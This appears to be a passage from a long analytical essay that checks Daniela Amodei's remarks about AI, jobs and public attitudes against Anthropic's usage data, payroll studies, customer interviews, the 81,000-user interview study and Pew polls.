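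In a separate March 2026 paper on AI and the labour market, Anthropic calculated each occupation's "observed exposure", the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude, giving more weight to automated use at work. TechInformed reports that computer programmers ranked first at 75%, customer service representatives ranked second, and data entry keyers reached 67%. Exposure does not mean that workers are being replaced, but if heavy automated use is the reason to single out customer service, programming should be included too.

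### From chat to agents

In the June edition, the first after the talk, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, because much of the work had moved to agents. Its researchers therefore rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and with Cowork, an agent for office work.

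Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of the gap arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more when making the same kind of thing. The median user took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a blog post in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

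Claude Code users choose Anthropic's more capable Opus models much more often, which may explain part of this. But among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People seem to delegate more partly because the product encourages it. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code may therefore be counted under automation instead of augmentation while keeping the same job. If many people switch, measured augmentation will fall even if nobody is replaced.

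One finding in the June edition supports Amodei. In work conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Greater output from Claude therefore came with more user involvement, at least in these conversations. But the comparison covers only chat and Cowork, and excludes Claude Code, where people delegate most.

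### Why a helped worker can still mean fewer jobs

Even perfect data on interactions could not show whether AI complements workers or replaces them, because it would describe conversations rather than jobs. Suppose an office employs ten translators, and each works back and forth with Claude and finishes 25% more pages. If the number of pages to translate stays the same, eight people can do the work of ten. If cheaper translation brings in 25% more pages, all ten keep their jobs, and if it brings in 50% more, the office needs 12. The usage records would show augmentation in all three cases, but the number of jobs would depend on how much more translation customers wanted at the lower price.

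Automation can also leave everyone employed. A product design team at Anthropic wrote short pieces of text for the company's website, such as greetings, until it began using AI for them in the spring of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. AI replaced the original task completely, but the company was growing very fast and had other work for the team. In a shrinking company, the same change could have led to layoffs.

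Usage records also contain only the people who use Claude. A graduate whom a company decided not to hire leaves no trace in them.

### Unemployment and payrolls

Figures for the whole American economy support Daniela Amodei up to a point. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, about the level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. The month before, Dario Amodei had suggested that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". That could be true even if McCrory is right, because Dario Amodei was talking about the future.

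Anthropic's March paper on the labour market also found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. But it found tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 for those jobs. That kind of change can easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures, because American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation, and one who gives up looking for a job in the field and works in a café counts as employed.

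Payroll records are better for this purpose because they show who is working, how old they are and what they do. The best-known study of them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, which uses monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. Among older workers in the most exposed occupations, employment held steady or grew. The researchers compared jobs within the same company, so a company that cut staff in every job would not produce this result.

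They also used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which people mostly use it to augment their work. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. This is good evidence that the distinction Amodei relied on has some connection to jobs, but the fall in the first group counts against the conclusion she drew from that distinction.

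Critics have offered other explanations for the fall. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a 2022 change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The fall also began very soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the same pattern after leaving out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home, which makes it less likely that the pandemic and technology-sector explanations account for the whole fall. They do not claim to have ruled out all other causes. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that the Stanford researchers trace the gap mostly to weaker hiring and leave open how much of it AI caused.

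Other researchers found little or no effect. In October 2025, economists at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1% two years after ChatGPT's release.

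These results can be reconciled with the Stanford study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of any workforce, and a 13% change among them would hardly show in a national average. The Danish study is strong evidence that AI had not harmed the typical worker who already had a job. It is weaker evidence about people looking for their first job, and its data end in 2024, before businesses used agents much.

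Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard studied hiring in 2025, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies. Some of these companies had advertised for people to help them adopt generative AI. Junior employment at those companies fell compared with the others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, but the Stanford researchers found the same pattern.

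### Interviews at 58 customers

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, gives evidence on how this happens inside companies. Three economists conducted 66 interviews for it at 58 American businesses that use Claude. The businesses included hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers, and the researchers chose them for variety, according to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026). The study's proportions therefore don't apply to American business as a whole.

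According to Neely, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that hired less were growing without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving positions empty after people resigned. One company used an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use Claude to query its databases themselves.

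If Amodei meant that AI rarely leads to dismissals, these interviews support her claim. But the company that no longer needs its planned reviewers has still replaced their work without dismissing any reviewers, so a count of layoffs would show that no one there was affected.

A business can truthfully report that it dismissed nobody even if its supplier dismissed workers after losing the contract. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine of the 58 businesses had cut outsourced work, including software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal adds that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first.

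Most of the benefits went to the companies. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest. At one company, an executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. AI was clearly helping these employees do their work, but it was less clear who would benefit. They had some reason to keep quiet, since a manager who learned that a job now took 30 hours a week might add more work or leave the next vacancy unfilled.

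Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the sample presumably left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. A manager may also credit AI for a hiring freeze that has more to do with weak sales, because that explanation is more flattering. On the other hand, reduced hiring is not an especially welcome finding for Anthropic, whose president had told students that AI was an enabler of work.

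### Customer service

Customer service is the one field where Amodei said AI was replacing people, and the usage records offer some support for this. Anthropic reports that automated help with payments and bills is common in API traffic, and concludes that customer service jobs may be more likely to change as AI spreads. Customer service is also one of the exposed occupations in which employment of young people fell in the Stanford payroll data.

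Even here, companies can replace workers with AI without dismissing anyone, because many call centre workers leave every year. Suppose 300 of a call centre's 1,000 employees resign in a year, and a chatbot takes over a fifth of the calls. The company can shrink to 800 by hiring 100 people instead of 300. AI has then replaced the 200 people the company would otherwise have hired, and neither usage records nor layoff counts would include them.

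### Anthropic's own workforce

Amodei could have found evidence about hiring in her own company. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's employment records, use of AI and hiring decisions. They found that it was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. To check whether better hires explained the gains, they followed the same people over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour a human worked.

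The share of junior employees among Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The falling shares alone don't show that Anthropic hired fewer beginners, because the company was growing. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* says that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that the number of technical jobs kept rising. If a team of 100 with 21 juniors triples and ends up with 14% juniors, it has 42 of them, twice as many as before. Similarly, if new hires triple from 100 to 300 while the junior share falls from 27% to 9%, the number of juniors hired stays at 27.

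Two other findings make that more likely. Advertised junior jobs fell steeply after December 2025, and in an internal survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

That survey took place in April 2026, a month before the Stanford talk. By then, according to Wallstreetcn, engineering and research teams were already systematically giving junior posts lower priority. A noticeable share of Anthropic's technical managers had already said that AI had reduced their need for new hires when Amodei told students that it was not replacing work, though she may not have seen the answers, which Anthropic published only in October. Hiring fewer people isn't quite the same as replacing workers, but it has much the same effect on a student looking for a first job.

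Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the study. The study appeared when, according to the Guardian, Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Their suspicion is reasonable. Investors like hearing that each employee produces more, and a company that sells AI agents gains when other companies believe that agents can do junior work. The figures could also have other explanations. A famous company with plenty of money can choose experienced engineers over beginners, and one that triples in a year needs people who can work without much supervision. But the managers were asked specifically about AI, and they answered months before the study was published.

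Anthropic is also an unusual employer because its staff know Claude better than almost anyone, get new models early and work in a business whose revenue has grown enormously. Other companies may adopt agents more slowly, which would delay the effect on hiring, but few are growing fast enough to find a new job for everyone whose old tasks disappear.

### Will software developers survive?

Amodei's forecast that software developers would write less code has largely come true at Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The State of AI, which takes the 80% figure from *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, notes that it describes code, not people.

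A company can have AI write 80% of its code and still keep all its programmers. If it produces five times as much code as before, the remaining 20% is as much as people wrote before AI. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that engineers' code contributions rose fivefold in six months. But more code isn't always more useful software, and most companies would struggle to find a use for five times as much.

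Her forecast that developers would spend more time with customers and product managers is harder to confirm. Technical employees at Anthropic who don't manage anyone now spend 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and independence and less on technical expertise. Both changes fit her picture of developers dealing more with people. But much of the time employees save on coding goes to supervising agents. The share of Claude sessions spent on work such as building tools to monitor agents rose from 10% to 22%, and one employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". This work keeps developers employed but doesn't bring them much closer to customers.

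Developers also face a threat from amateurs who build their own software. Huxiu reports that, among the 58 businesses, a former airport operations manager used AI to build software for tracking vehicles. Quality inspectors at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, made a tool to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that they were using Python. But someone has to fix these programs when they break. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after working out the full cost. Maintenance could keep many professional developers employed, particularly if many more amateurs start producing software.

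Amodei's forecast is most doubtful for beginners. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak in the Stanford payroll data, while older developers did much better. Experienced developers can judge whether an agent's code is right, partly because they spent years writing and repairing code. Neely argues that if companies hire no beginners to do that work for five years, they will be short of mid-level experts in ten years.

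Companies seem to have good reason to keep training beginners, but each would rather a competitor paid for it. A junior developer takes years to train and can then leave for a better offer, so a company can train nobody and hire people others have trained, until too many companies do the same. Some law firms have found a partial answer, according to Huxiu. Claude now drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write, and the juniors review the drafts with a senior lawyer to learn what to look for. Software teams could do this too, though a senior developer's time is expensive and nobody yet knows whether people learn as much from correcting a draft as from writing one.

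The chief executives who ask Amodei about a daughter's choice of major are asking about this group. Even if software development survives as an occupation, the daughter will need a first job. Those were harder to find in 2026 than a few years earlier, but a first-year student will not graduate until about 2030, and both the models and the demand for software could change a great deal before then. The evidence supports Amodei's first answer, that nobody knows, better than it supports her guess.

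## Who fears AI: the interviews with 81,000 Claude users

Amodei told the students that people in developing countries are "much more optimistic" about AI than people in richer ones. In McDowell's transcript, she says people in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) are "almost universally" excited about a technology that might make the world fairer. She said people in the United States, Europe and parts of Asia are more anxious because they like things the way they are.

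She attributed this to "some other data that we've collected", probably Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 people, which she cited a few minutes later and which include figures by region. The interviews support her claim about which regions are more hopeful, but the difference is much smaller than she made it sound. About 76% of those interviewed in Sub-Saharan Africa were positive about AI, compared with 64% in Western Europe.

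### How Anthropic ran the interviews

In December 2025, a pop-up window in Claude.ai invited users to a 10 to 15 minute interview with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts open-ended conversations in writing. Anthropic (2025) kept the invitation open for a week to people with free or paid personal accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

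Claude asked everyone the same main questions and added follow-up questions based on their answers. In a transcript one participant posted, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, Claude first asks what the person last used a chatbot for, then what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later in the interview, Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, and whether anyone could develop AI in ways that went against it or their values.

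Claude also sorted the finished transcripts. It assigned each person one main hope but recorded every fear they mentioned, so the percentages for fears add up to more than 100. Claude, rather than the participants themselves, then rated each person's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a score of 5 or more as positive.

Of the 112,846 people who took part, Anthropic discarded about 32,000 (29%) because their interviews were "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", as benn notes in *Compacting*, a blog essay about the study. A study like this needs a filter, but people who type one-word answers may be less keen on AI than people who write paragraphs. Of the remaining participants, 67% were positive about AI. If only half of the discarded participants had been positive, the figure for everyone would be 62%.

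Amodei got one detail wrong when she said that some of the 81,000 were Claude users and some used other AI tools. Anthropic invited all of them through their Claude.ai accounts, so her description makes them sound more like the general public than they were. Many presumably used other tools as well, and they talked about AI in general, so Anthropic removed the names of rival products. She may have been thinking of an earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 workers, whom Anthropic recruited through crowdworking platforms.

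The interviewees weren't typical even of Claude's users. Anthropic doesn't offer the interviewer in its products for businesses, so the study left out people who use Claude only through an employer. The Decoder notes that people who took up AI on their own are more likely to say it gave them new abilities than people who were given it by an employer. They may also be less likely to resent it.

### Can an AI model interview people?

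Anthropic believes this is the largest study ever to collect what people say in their own words, known as qualitative research. The two largest earlier projects it found were the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony and a World Bank project on poverty, each with around 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible but adds that the earlier projects were of a different order of depth and seriousness.

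The World Bank's study, from the late 1990s, took almost 400 people two years, by benn's count, while Anthropic's took 25 people three months. But the World Bank's researchers met the people they were studying in person. A team leader in Bosnia described a young note-taker crying silently during a discussion, and researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that they had come to see their own country differently. benn worries that nobody learns this much about other people by reading a machine's summary of an interview that a machine also conducted.

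In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) make a related argument from their experience of interviewing. A human interviewer notices tone and manner, and people tell different things to different interviewers. For example, someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. Claude has no life history to share and, in their view, can't reflect on how its assumptions affect what people say. They conclude that Anthropic collected qualitative data without doing qualitative research.

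Their objection matters more for interpreting what one person meant than for counting how many people mentioned jobs. They also overstate how rigid the interviewer was, since Claude adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. But their point about background could also apply to the regional figures. A Ugandan and a Dane both talked to an American company's product, and one may have been franker than the other.

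In some ways participants were surprisingly frank. The greeting in the published transcript includes a request not to share anything private, such as health details. Yet in an appendix that benn quotes, Anthropic's researchers say that people talked about grief, mental health crises and money troubles, which the researchers rarely hear about in ordinary interviews. They say this is because admitting weakness to a machine has few social consequences.

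Direct comparisons between human and AI interviewers are recent. In a pilot study of a different system, *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers scored 946 responses from interviews led by trained people or by AI. They found no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. The AI-led interviews produced more text in total because the AI wrote its questions faster. The researchers called the results promising but said they by no means showed that AI could replace an expert interviewer. *Can AI interview?* (2026), published in October, calls the lack of a systematic comparison a critical gap in the research.

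Another problem is that Anthropic used its own product to ask people what they thought of such products. When it tested the interviewer on the 1,250 workers, Anthropic warned that people may answer differently if they know they are talking to an AI model about AI. In that test, 65% of the workers said they mainly used AI to work alongside them, but only 47% of tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use at the time looked like that. The comparison is rough because the workers and the Claude users were different people, but it suggests that people describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it looks in the logs.

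### What people were afraid of

The most common fear was that AI would get things wrong, which 26.7% of participants mentioned. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, followed by the loss of human autonomy at 21.9% and cognitive atrophy, meaning the loss of skill or of the habit of thinking, at 16.3%. Fewer participants mentioned weak governance (14.7%), misinformation (13.6%), surveillance (13.1%) and malicious use (13.0%). Participants raised 2.3 fears on average, and about 11% raised none.

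Like the business customers Amodei described, individual users did not want a model that made things up. But 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted, while only 6.7% mentioned extinction or AI escaping human control, the dangers Anthropic is best known for warning about. A company that listened only to these users would work hard on accuracy and might loosen some of its safeguards.

Amodei took from these interviews the feeling of no longer engaging one's brain, which she believed was the source of "a lot of the anxiety around AI". Many participants did describe this feeling. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts wondered about losing the ability to read them unaided. A South Korean participant got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and felt ashamed.

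But cognitive atrophy was only the fourth most common fear. It overlaps with the fear of losing autonomy, which Anthropic defined to include people becoming passive. One Japanese student said that even the opinion they had just given did not feel like their own. Between 22% and 38% of participants raised at least one of the two fears, depending on how many raised both. That is enough to justify "a lot". But worry about jobs and the economy predicted how people felt about AI overall better than any other fear, so the figures don't make this feeling the main source of anxiety.

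Open questions also tend to produce low percentages, since people mention whatever comes to mind. When Anthropic (2026) gave Americans a list of harms in a separate poll, 56% said they feared cognitive dependency and 64% feared job losses. Open answers are therefore better for comparing fears than for estimating how many people have each one.

Teachers (24%) and academics (19%) were the most likely to report signs of cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students, followed by students themselves (16%). Only 4% of tradespeople reported it, while 45% said AI had helped them learn. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people have chosen to learn something, and is more likely to be used as a shortcut in schools and universities. This fits Amodei's distinction between using Claude as a tutor and using it to cheat. But these are people's impressions, and only experiments can show whether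 anyone's thinking got worse.

People were more likely to fear for their jobs in occupations with higher observed exposure, a measure based on records of what people do with Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to identify people who said AI was already replacing them or would do so soon. The share who felt threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. On that trend, programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would be about 9 points more likely to feel threatened than people in an occupation with 5% exposure.

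People early in their careers were also much more worried than senior workers, which fits the payroll data on young workers. The people AI had sped up most were especially nervous, and so were those it had slowed down. Some of those slowed down were artists and writers who didn't find AI useful in their own work but expected to lose customers to it. The evidence is limited because Claude had to guess people's occupations from passing remarks and could work out a career stage for only about half of them.

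### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic looked for separate camps of people who welcome AI and people who dread it, and mostly did not find them, although Amodei's remarks about regions could suggest such a division. It paired five benefits with five related harms and counted how many people mentioned each one anywhere in the interview.

| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Related harm | People who mentioned it | People who had seen the harm themselves |
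|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | Work that only seems faster | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

The link was strongest between valuing emotional support and fearing dependence. If the two were unrelated, about 2% of all participants (12% of the 16% who valued support) would have mentioned both. About 6% did, three times as many. (The Next Web mistakenly gives the same figure for learning and cognitive atrophy.) Most of those who valued AI's support did not mention dependence, so the higher rate shows that the two are associated, not that most people feel torn.

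The interview itself may have produced some of this link. Claude asked people what they hoped for and then what might go against that hope, which invites them to name a matching fear. Talkative people also mention more hopes and more fears. Anthropic replies that the link would then be about equally strong for every pair, whereas people mentioned both sides between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the pair. That variation is a good reason to think the interview doesn't explain the whole link, but it could still explain a link of 1.6 times chance in every pair.

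The link was weakest for money, where some people had the hopes and others had the fears. Some 47% of entrepreneurs and other self-employed people said AI had already brought them real economic benefits, compared with 14% of employees in institutions. Among freelance artists and writers, 23% described benefits and 17% said AI had already made their position precarious.

About 4% of participants had experienced or observed economic displacement, the harm that matters most to Amodei's argument about work, and another 14% only expected it. This is consistent with her claim that AI had replaced few workers so far. But people looking for a first job could not easily know whether they had missed out on one because of AI.

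### Is the Global South "almost universally" hopeful?

The table gives Anthropic's regional figures, starting with the least positive region.

| Region | Interviews (rounded) | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
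| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Central Asia | Rounds to zero thousand | 31.1% | 15.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Amodei ranked the regions correctly. Users in Europe, North America, Oceania and East Asia are less positive about AI than those in poorer regions. Her phrase "parts of Asia" also fits the difference between East Asia and the rest of the continent.

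But the gap between the two ends of the table is only about 11 points. In a group of eight participants, about six would be positive in Sub-Saharan Africa and five in Western Europe. We would not call six out of eight "almost universal", and if we did, five out of eight could hardly count as anxious. Nor did the share of positive participants fall below 60% in any country. (That presumably covers only countries with enough interviews, because in a country with three participants, two gloomy ones would bring it down to 33%.)

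Her phrase also suggests that more people in poorer regions had no fears than the interviews found. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the most hopeful region, 18% of participants raised no concern about AI. That is roughly double the share in North America, but the other 82% were worried about something.

Anthropic's chart labels the figures in the third column "negative", which makes the rich regions look gloomier than they were. The average of 33% is what remains after subtracting the 67% who scored 5 or more. It therefore appears to include everyone who scored 4, the middle of the scale, which would mean they expected AI to do as much good as harm.

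On a more generous reading, Amodei was describing people's hopes for AI, not their overall scores. Someone can see a huge opportunity in AI and still be too worried to score 5. Her phrase "equalizing force" matches what some participants said. An entrepreneur in Cameroon, who could not afford many failures, called AI an equaliser, and one in Uganda said that people outside the United States and Britain struggle to get funding and have to build something that works. Participants in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia were more likely to want AI for starting a business. Learning was the main hope of 14% of participants in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. These hopes were more common in poorer regions, but the figures don't show that nearly everyone there shared them.

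Her explanation for anxiety in rich countries, that people like things the way they are, has less support. Concerns about governance stood out in North America (18%) and Oceania (19%), and concerns about surveillance and privacy stood out in Western Europe (17%). People who fear that companies or governments will misuse AI may want a lot to change. In East Asia, people worried less about control and more about AI's effects on themselves, with 18% mentioning cognitive atrophy and 13% a loss of meaning.

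### Why participants in poorer regions were more positive

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Random variation would normally move the figure for Sub-Saharan Africa, based on 2,000 interviews, by about 2 points, and the figure for Western Europe, based on 15,000, by less than 1. The figure for Central Asia is much less certain. If it comes from fewer than 500 people, as the rounding suggests, it could easily be off by 4 points or more, enough to move the region several places up or down the table.

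Anthropic offers several explanations, the first being that participants in poorer regions worried less about jobs. Across the 12 regions, worry about jobs correlated strongly with a lack of positive feeling, at about 0.7. The correlation partly reflects the method, because Claude judged people's feelings from the same transcripts in which they talked about losing their jobs.

Even so, worry about jobs can't account for most of the 11-point gap. It was only 4.3 points more common in Western Europe than in Sub-Saharan Africa. Even if all those extra worriers would otherwise have been positive about AI, that would explain only 4.3 of the 11 points. The rest must come from something else, or from Western Europeans worrying more intensely, which a count of mentions would not pick up.

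Anthropic also suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead rather than a threat. This is close to what Amodei said, and the entrepreneurs' remarks support it. Its other suggestion is that AI has spread less in these regions, so losing a job to it may still seem abstract, especially to people with more immediate money problems. If that is right, some of the optimism will fade as AI spreads, and the hopeful regions Amodei described may only be at an earlier stage of adoption.

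Differences in language and manners could also matter. Claude had to put a warm reply from Lagos and a reserved one from Tokyo on the same seven-point scale. According to the appendix that benn quotes, people at Anthropic checked the automatic sorting by hand, which should have caught large errors. But if Claude had a slight, consistent tendency to read enthusiastic phrasing as optimism, it would be hard to notice and could account for a few points of the gap.

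The most serious problem is selection bias, which Anthropic acknowledges in saying that Claude's users are probably early adopters. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 adults, 600 of whom like AI. In the poorer country, only 100 people use Claude, and 90 of them like AI. In the richer one, 400 people use it, including many who need it for work, and 280 of them like AI. Interviews with users would find 90% positive in the poorer country and 70% in the richer one, even though 60% of adults in both countries like AI.

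The bias could also work the other way. People in rich countries who dislike AI can refuse to use it, and Anthropic would not have interviewed those who did. In that case the true gap between rich and poor countries would be wider than 11 points, and Amodei's "much more optimistic" could be right even though these interviews don't show it. To find out, we need polls that include people who don't use AI.

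## Who uses AI and who fears it: polls of the general public

Shortly before comparing hopes in rich and poor countries, Amodei described who uses AI. In McDowell's transcript, she says the impressive totals have "a demographic component". She said users are more often college-educated, male and well-off, and that race plays a part. She also said use is "really not equally distributed" around the world. She thought it was so early that the starting gun had only just gone off.

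Polls of the general public, which include people who don't use AI, can test these claims.

### Education and sex

Amodei is right about education, at least in the United States. In early 2025 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked Americans whether they had ever used ChatGPT. About half of college graduates had, compared with 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

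Chatbot use has grown since then. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll from May 2026 in which 65% of American adults had used a chatbot in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Use grew in every demographic group, especially among people of color, parents and workers. Among adults without jobs, 49% used a chatbot weekly. Gaps between groups, such as graduates and everyone else, may remain, because use could have risen by the same amount in each. But with about two-thirds of adults using chatbots every week, adoption is well past its start. Her remark about the starting gun better fits the example she gave, coding agents such as Claude Code, which she said most of the world's developers had not yet taken up.

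Her description of the typical user also fits heavy users better than users in general. In November and December 2025, Anthropic polled 51,993 Americans for a new survey series called Anthropic Public Record. About 6% used AI every day both at work and in their private lives, and this group was younger and more likely to be male, urban and college-educated than the general public.

The gap between men and women depends on the product. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. In the months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about 80% of the names they could classify were masculine. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. First names are a crude measure of gender, but that alone can't explain such a large change. So the gap on the most popular chatbot had closed almost a year before Amodei spoke.

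Claude's users seem to be very different. In April 2026 Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey, which asks Claude users about their work. Women made up only 12% of the roughly 9,700 people in its final sample. The share among all Claude users could well be higher, because Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions and men may have been more willing to answer. Still, "more men than women" may describe Amodei's customers better than it describes AI users in general.

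Compared with men in similar occupations, the women in this sample also handed whole tasks to Claude less often, by 7.3 percentage points, and did less of their work in Claude Code. If that holds more widely, men and women could be equally likely to use AI while men remained much more likely to use agents.

### Use around the world

Amodei is also right that use is uneven across countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of population, so a country with average use per person would score 1. Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2 in September 2025.

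The gap between countries has since grown slightly. In its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of all per-person use, up from 45%. The measure adds up each country's use per person, so a small country counts as much as a large one. If use per person were the same in 120 countries, any 20 of them would account for 17%. The gap between US states narrowed, but more slowly than before, with the share of the ten leading states falling from 40% to 38%. At the latest rate, people in every state would use Claude about equally in five to nine years.

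The three-point change is small and concerns one company's product. OpenAI's data look more encouraging. Chatterji and his colleagues found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But a country that grows fast from a low base can still fall further behind. If one country goes from 2 users per 100 people to 6 while another goes from 40 to 50, use triples in the first and grows by a quarter in the second, but the gap between them widens from 38 users per 100 people to 44.

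People who start using AI late may remain at a disadvantage. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The difference was 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same tasks, and 4 when they also controlled for country, model and type of use. Practice could explain the difference, but so could people giving up on Claude after having little success with it.

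The usage records also help explain why Claude users in poorer countries might be unusual. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Programmers in Bangalore may have good reason to welcome or fear AI, but their views tell us little about those of farmers in Bihar.

### Are people in poorer countries more hopeful?

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in the spring of 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

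Half of Americans and half of Italians were mostly concerned about AI, the highest shares in the poll, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The shares were much lower in India (19%) and South Korea (16%). The American and Indian figures fit Amodei's account, but South Korea's does not, because it is a rich country. Pew Research Center also found that roughly half of Brazilians were mostly concerned, about the same as in Australia and Greece, although Brazil is in the Global South, which she described as hopeful.

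The figures for excitement fit her account even less well. Gondola, which relayed Pew's results, lists Israel first with 29% mostly excited, followed by South Korea and Sweden with 22% and Nigeria with 20%. The United States had 10% and Canada 9%. Nigerians were twice as likely as Americans to be mostly excited, but no more likely than Swedes. Amodei's phrase "almost universally" is clearly wrong for Nigerians, since four out of five did not choose that answer.

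Some people may also report low concern because they have barely heard of AI, rather than because they are hopeful about it. Only 14% of Indians told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans.

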